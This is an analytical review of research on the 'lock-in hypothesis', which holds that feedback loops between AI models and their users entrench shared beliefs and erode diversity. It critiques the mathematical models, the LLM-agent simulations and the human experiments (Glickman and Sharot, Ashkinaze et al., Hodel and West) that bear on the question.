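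In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues concede that a very large N does not automatically produce lock-in, because people tend to trust larger groups less. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private conversation with five friends. They don't specify how quickly trust falls as the group grows. If either a or b fell in inverse proportion to the number of users, the condition would no longer depend on group size.

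Group size also matters for personalized assistants. The Lock-in Hypothesis argues that tailoring a model to each person only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, since lock-in can occur with any number of agents. With a single user, however, lock-in occurs only if ab exceeds 1. Trust of 0.2 in each direction gives 0.04, far below that threshold, but the same trust among 100 users gives 4, which is above it.

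The paper names two forces that work against lock-in, fact-checking by people and sources of AI capability that do not depend on human opinion, but leaves their effect an open question. The equations suggest that extra readings at a steady rate would make the frozen belief more accurate but would not prevent lock-in, because the threshold doesn't depend on the quality of the readings. To prevent lock-in, fact-checking would have to reduce b, the credit users give the AI, or help users recognise their own opinions when the AI repeats them.

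For values, there may be no true number to estimate. The readings could stand for a person's impressions of what they would endorse on reflection, but then μ may differ between people. Below the threshold, users' own readings keep a constant share of their beliefs, so their differences persist. Above it, the AI's share grows until it makes up their whole belief, and all users end up with the same blend of what they valued in the first rounds. The model therefore predicts a loss of diversity even when there is no true answer. It does not show whether the blend is better or worse than the views it replaced.

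### Older models of naive learning

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) is an earlier economic model of this kind of double counting. It describes people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. In the model, a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy, and opinions on many separate issues line up along a single left-right spectrum.

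In the standard model in this field, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of their neighbours' opinions. The weights add up to 1, so the model has no measure of confidence that could grow without limit. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove that a large crowd reaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero as the crowd grows. An AI that everyone consults would break this condition. Suppose that each person gives equal weight to their own opinion and the AI's, and the AI gives its own opinion the same weight as each person's. The AI's share of influence then approaches one third, however many people join, so a third of its initial error stays in everyone's final opinion. The AI's own errors play no special part in the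 lock-in model.

The closest earlier result is in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2017). Its agents choose between a finite number of possibilities, keep receiving evidence, and treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of what those neighbours know. In the simplest version, the group is sure to learn the truth only if the weights each agent gives to its own and its neighbours' beliefs add up to exactly 1. If the sum is above 1, early evidence dominates, and agents become certain of a falsehood with positive probability. If it is below 1, they stay uncertain forever because old information fades. The agents in the 2025 model by Qiu and colleagues avoid permanent uncertainty because they add their complete private record again every round. The main mechanism of the 2025 model was therefore already known. Its contribution is to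 apply that mechanism to an AI that learns from its users, with a threshold in terms of trust and group size.

### Later models of people and AI

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to the DeGroot model. Everyone receives one signal at the start and no further evidence. The AI's output follows the rule

next output = ρ × last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs,

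where a low ρ means fast updating. People then mix this output with their neighbours' opinions. Beliefs always converge to some weighted average of the initial signals, and the group errs when it gives some people's signals too much weight.

When a majority group and a minority group mostly talk among themselves, some choices of training weights improve on having no AI in every situation considered, provided the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold. Above that threshold, practically none do. The proof requires the range of segregation considered to extend to extreme levels. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, the range must include cases where people are more than 40 times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Acemoglu and colleagues say this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

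In the DeepMind model by Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, faster updating reduced the extra lag that assistants cause. Users in that model face a changing environment, so an up-to-date copy of their values is useful. When no new evidence arrives, fast updating only recirculates existing opinions sooner.

Changing the training data to favour the minority does not reliably help. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, when people rely on the AI only a little, this change helps at moderate levels of segregation and does harm when segregation is very low or very high. Using a separate AI system for each topic works better, and for every topic it improves on having no AI. That result assumes that each system learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic, and that this group relies on it more than the other group does.

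Other models let people's abilities or efforts change. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human cognition, data quality and model capability in three equations, and reports a critical level of reliance on AI beyond which the system degenerates. The paper's simulation has no such critical level, because with the linear relations it uses, the equations have a single equilibrium that is stable at every positive level of reliance and moves smoothly as reliance rises. The reported threshold is the point where the curve for data quality bends most sharply. Wu and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and not quantitatively validated. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) uses five variables, including the size and quality of the shared archive, and finds growth, stagnation, rebound, oscillation and collapse in different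 scenarios.

In the lock-in model, people keep taking readings forever, even when the readings hardly affect anyone's belief. A related line of economic work drops this assumption. In its model, accurate AI advice makes people put in less effort, and public knowledge decays without the effort that used to produce it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that knowledge collapses in that model only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. If they did, lock-in could be worse than Qiu and colleagues predict, because even someone willing to reconsider would have little new evidence.

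People may also reject what an AI tells them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn from an AI that tracks the population's average. The simulations reproduce Rogers' paradox, a standard result in which easy copying leaves a population no better off in the long run. The paradox disappears when people can override the AI and learn for themselves after copied knowledge fails.

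Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, predicts that diversity will first fall and then recover. AI makes ideas more uniform, but uniform ideas spread more easily between fields, where people can combine them in new ways. The recovery comes only if people select and rework what the AI produces, which would amount to a lower b in the lock-in model. Ghafouri's framework is conceptual, without equations, and two outcomes would refute it: a decline in novelty with no recovery, or an immediate rise with no dip. But Ghafouri does not specify how long the dip should last, so a decline that ends in lock-in could look the same for years as one that will reverse.

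## Simulated populations and experiments with people, 2025 to 2026

The equations leave out how a language model condenses many opinions into one answer. To study this, Qiu and colleagues ran simulations in which language models play both the people and the AI they consult. They discarded their first design and explain why in an appendix.

### The discarded simulation

One hundred simulated users shared a list of 100 short statements on factual and moral questions, ranked by importance. In each round, every user picked a statement at random and asked a chatbot tutor about the part that seemed least certain. The user then added a new statement of up to ten words and moved one statement up or down the ranking. The tutor could read the list but not edit it. The 100 additions doubled the list, and the program then cut it back to the top 100.

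Two of the three runs each collapsed into a single topic. Research integrity dominated the first from round 700 onwards, and its ten highest-ranked statements at round 1,000 were all about research and its methods. The thalamus, a part of the brain, dominated the second from round 1,900. The collapse, which looked like lock-in, disappeared when the team removed the cap on the list.

A cap on the list's length can produce such a takeover even without the tutor's influence. Each new statement is based on an old one, and each round deletes half the list. A topic that loses its last statement rarely returns, so topics disappear one by one. Geneticists call the same process drift. In a population of fixed size, one gene variant eventually replaces the others even if it has no advantage.

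Qiu and colleagues concluded that the cap was the main cause of the collapse, an explanation they call "a different hypothesis from our main thesis here". They deserve credit for reporting this, because the collapsing lists would have made persuasive evidence for their thesis. The simulation they did publish needs the same scrutiny, since agreement among its agents could also have causes other than the feedback loop.

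### One round of the published version

The published simulation has 100 agents, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. They consult an "authority", a language model that bases its views on theirs. According to the main text, the authority is also GPT-4.1-Nano, but a table in the appendix lists Llama 3.1 8B.

The four topics come from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. One post argues that history will remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she did not step down from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. She died in office in 2020. The other three are about the quality of public debate since Donald Trump's first election, the benefits of population decline, and a court ruling on political spending.

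The appendix prints several exchanges from the Ginsburg run. In the first, an agent starts with the belief that Ginsburg's pride damaged her legacy. The authority receives this belief along with five from the group, two critical of her and three sympathetic. It is instructed to choose the existing belief closest to its own, and it answers that her decision reflected resilience and dedication. A second prompt gives the agent this answer and adds that the authority "has expertise in this topic" and that the agent has "slightly elevated trust" in it. The agent's new belief is that her resilience justified staying.

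A larger model, GPT-4.1, rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. In the Ginsburg run, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Opinions on each of the four topics ended near either 0.1 or 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that this result held across eight runs with different topics and starting distributions.

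### Loop or leaning?

In the mathematical model, a locked-in group settles on a blend of its early beliefs, so two equal camps would end up near the middle rather than at an extreme. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Agents must take an "unambiguous stance" and may not call the question a complex issue, and the authority must choose one belief rather than average several.

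Drift may again have contributed to the agents' agreement. The paper describes an authority that reads all the agents' opinions and broadcasts one view, but each printed prompt contains only five group opinions, and each agent gets its own answer. If every agent copied one random opinion from the previous round, chance alone would leave 100 agents with a single opinion after about 200 rounds on average, the length of the Ginsburg run. The agents do more than copy at random, but without a comparison, their agreement is weak evidence of reinforcement.

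The program may also have had a fault. In two of the five printed exchanges, the belief that reached the agent differs from the one the authority gave. In one, the authority called Ginsburg's decision a complex balance of duty and resilience, but the agent received its own opinion that staying was selfish. The agent then cited "the authority's confirmation" and took a harder line. This is the double counting that the hypothesis describes, but here the software seems to have caused it.

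The model's own leanings are another possible cause. Qiu and colleagues describe a group that went from strongly agreeing with one stance on population decline to strongly disagreeing with it. A loop that reinforces existing beliefs should have strengthened the original view. The tendency to retreat to hedged positions also varied with the language model used. In a simpler version, the agents were Bayesian formulas and only the authority was a language model. The agents' average belief that Barack Obama was a good president rose from 0.5 to 0.89.

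A control run could separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of a leaning toward one extreme by keeping the prompts and hiding the group's opinions from the authority. If the agents still drifted to the same extreme, the loop would not be responsible. The paper does not describe such a run or report whether changing the starting distribution changed which extreme the agents reached on a topic.

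There is some reason to expect drift without a group. Rational people cannot predict the direction of their next change of mind, because anyone who expects to be more convinced tomorrow should be more convinced already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, a study that Qiu co-led, turn this principle into a test. A judge model rates a language model's belief from 0 to 1 before and after it reasons, and the team fits

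change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

For a rational reasoner, M is 0. At M = 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 rises by 0.05 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.4. The team tested six models with three instructions on forecasting questions, r/ChangeMyView posts and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 cases. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasts and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. If M stayed at 0.103, a slight lean would double in about seven steps, so a model reasoning alone could reach an extreme belief well within 200 rounds.

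The tests did not include GPT-4.1-Nano. The effect is also less general than the 51 cases suggest. When two copies of a model debated each other, only 15 of 54 scores were significantly positive, none of them on forecasts. A positive score may also reflect style, since a model that opens cautiously and concludes firmly will score positive even if it never wavered. On forecasts, scores further from zero went with worse predictions, but He and colleagues could not show the same for paper reviews. Their test involves no users, outside evidence or retraining.

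Qiu and colleagues use their simulation to explore how lock-in might happen, and acknowledge that it simplifies how people acquire beliefs and how developers train models. They argue that it still captures three real features: language models pass users' beliefs back to them, models favour popular beliefs, and people trust information more when it comes through a model. They also want future simulations to give agents new evidence, because lock-in requires beliefs that resist it. The published simulation provides no such evidence, so it cannot test for this resistance. The authority in the simulation also receives opinions through its prompt and is never retrained. ProgressGym's Coevolve task did retrain its models, though perhaps not on data from the people they had influenced.

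### Herding with a control group

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) includes the comparison that the lock-in simulation lacks. The study adapted Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. It used 13 language models and 168,480 simulated listeners. Each listener picked four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

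For each model, one group of 1,440 listeners chose songs independently. Another 16 groups of 720 saw how often earlier listeners in their own group had recommended each song, and in eight of these groups the list also put the most recommended songs first. If a model's preferences alone decided the outcome, all the groups would favour the same songs. The team split the independent choices into random halves and found the two halves almost identical. The groups that saw the counts moved away from the independent ranking and ended with different winners, so feedback changed the outcome.

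The results also suggest that language models are poor substitutes for people. On average, the models' choices deviated from the independent ranking about nine times as much as people's had in Music Lab when the songs were listed in random order, and four times as much when they were listed by popularity. More capable models herded less. With the list ordered by popularity, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B deviated more than eight times as much. A population of small models may therefore exaggerate how readily people would converge.

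People also recovered better than the models. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices matched the independent ranking more closely than earlier ones did. The models showed no consistent recovery, although longer runs might have produced one. The comparison is rough because Music Lab participants listened to songs and could sample as many as they liked. In the simulation, each simulated listener influences the next through the counts, with no people and no retraining involved.

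### Bias passed from people to AI and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best experimental evidence for a feedback loop that includes people. Fifty participants saw each array of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether its average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.

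New participants then judged each array, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial judgments of each array became more biased as the session went on. In a parallel chain, people took the network's place.

| Share of arrays judged "more sad" | Chain with AI | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First participants | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or people who learned from them | 65.3% | 54.8% |
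| New participants, before any influence | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New participants, during the interaction | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The new participants' figure had reached 61.4% by the last block of trials with the AI. Their small initial bias had disappeared with practice before the interaction, so the AI brought back an error they had been correcting on their own.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they added the same tilt to random answers, it classified every array as sad, since that was the best guess available. The lock-in model doesn't include this mechanism, so real feedback could produce larger errors than the model implies.

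The label on the advice mattered too. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented human answers as the AI's, the figure was 32%. This fits the claim that people give more weight to advice they think comes from an AI. That extra weight also helped when the AI was right. In a second task, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and practice with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

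Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one pass, from people to an AI and on to other people. They did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced. If they had, the bias might have grown again or levelled off.

### When AI adds variety

A larger experiment found the opposite of what the lock-in hypothesis suggests. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre. Each volunteer first saw example ideas from earlier participants, mixed in some conditions with ideas from ChatGPT. The volunteer's own ideas then became examples for the next person, in chains of 20.

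Without AI, ideas grew more alike along the chain. With many AI examples, they did not, and ideas across the whole condition were more varied than without AI, whether or not the examples were labeled as AI. The ideas were no more creative on average. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI examples stopped people who were copying one another from converging.

This is good evidence that exposure to AI does not always reduce diversity, but it tests a different situation from the one in the hypothesis. The AI influenced the participants, and they influenced each other, but nothing they wrote reached the AI because the team had generated its ideas in advance with GPT-3.5. Those ideas added material from outside the chain, whereas an AI that had learned from the participants would have given them back more of their own ideas. The participants were also finding new uses for a tyre, which is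 different from giving up a belief.

Experiments with mixed groups of people and AI agents come closer to testing mutual influence. Hashemi and colleagues cite two from 2026. Shiiku and colleagues found that groups made up only of AI agents lost diversity when revising stories, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. Gaubert and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that opinions in mixed networks ended up less polarized. That second result is hard to interpret here, because polarization also falls when everyone converges on one view. In both experiments, participants influenced each other through what they saw from one another, not through retraining a model on it.

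### Would more models help?

If a single shared model creates an echo chamber, using a variety of models might weaken it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a version of this idea. They split Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, then pooled and shuffled the models' output and retrained the models on it, for ten rounds. They scored the models on how well they predicted real text.

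A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models did best, and with larger models the best number of models rose to 16. Mixing 10% of the original text back in at each round improved the scores but hardly changed the best number. Hodel and West argue that models with different training can each supply information the others lack. However, part of the benefit comes from dividing the data, because each of 16 models receives only a sixteenth of the degraded text and so deteriorates less.

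This experiment includes the retraining that the others lack, but it has no human participants. It also measures text prediction, and a model could predict Wikipedia well while spreading a false belief. The equations of the lock-in model suggest that a variety of AIs would help only under some conditions. If every user divides the same total trust among several AIs, and each AI learns from all users, the threshold for lock-in stays the same. If each AI has its own users and learns only from them, lock-in becomes less likely.

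### The missing trial

Qiu and colleagues called for a randomized trial of lock-in, but the face and brainstorming experiments don't provide one, because neither had an AI that learned from people it had already influenced. In a full test, one group could use a model that researchers keep retraining on that group's answers, while another group uses a model retrained on answers from people who have never used it. Researchers would then show both groups the same evidence against a belief they had come to hold, and compare how far each group changed its mind. On simple tasks this need not be expensive, since Glickman and Sharot's network learned its bias from only 5,000 answers.
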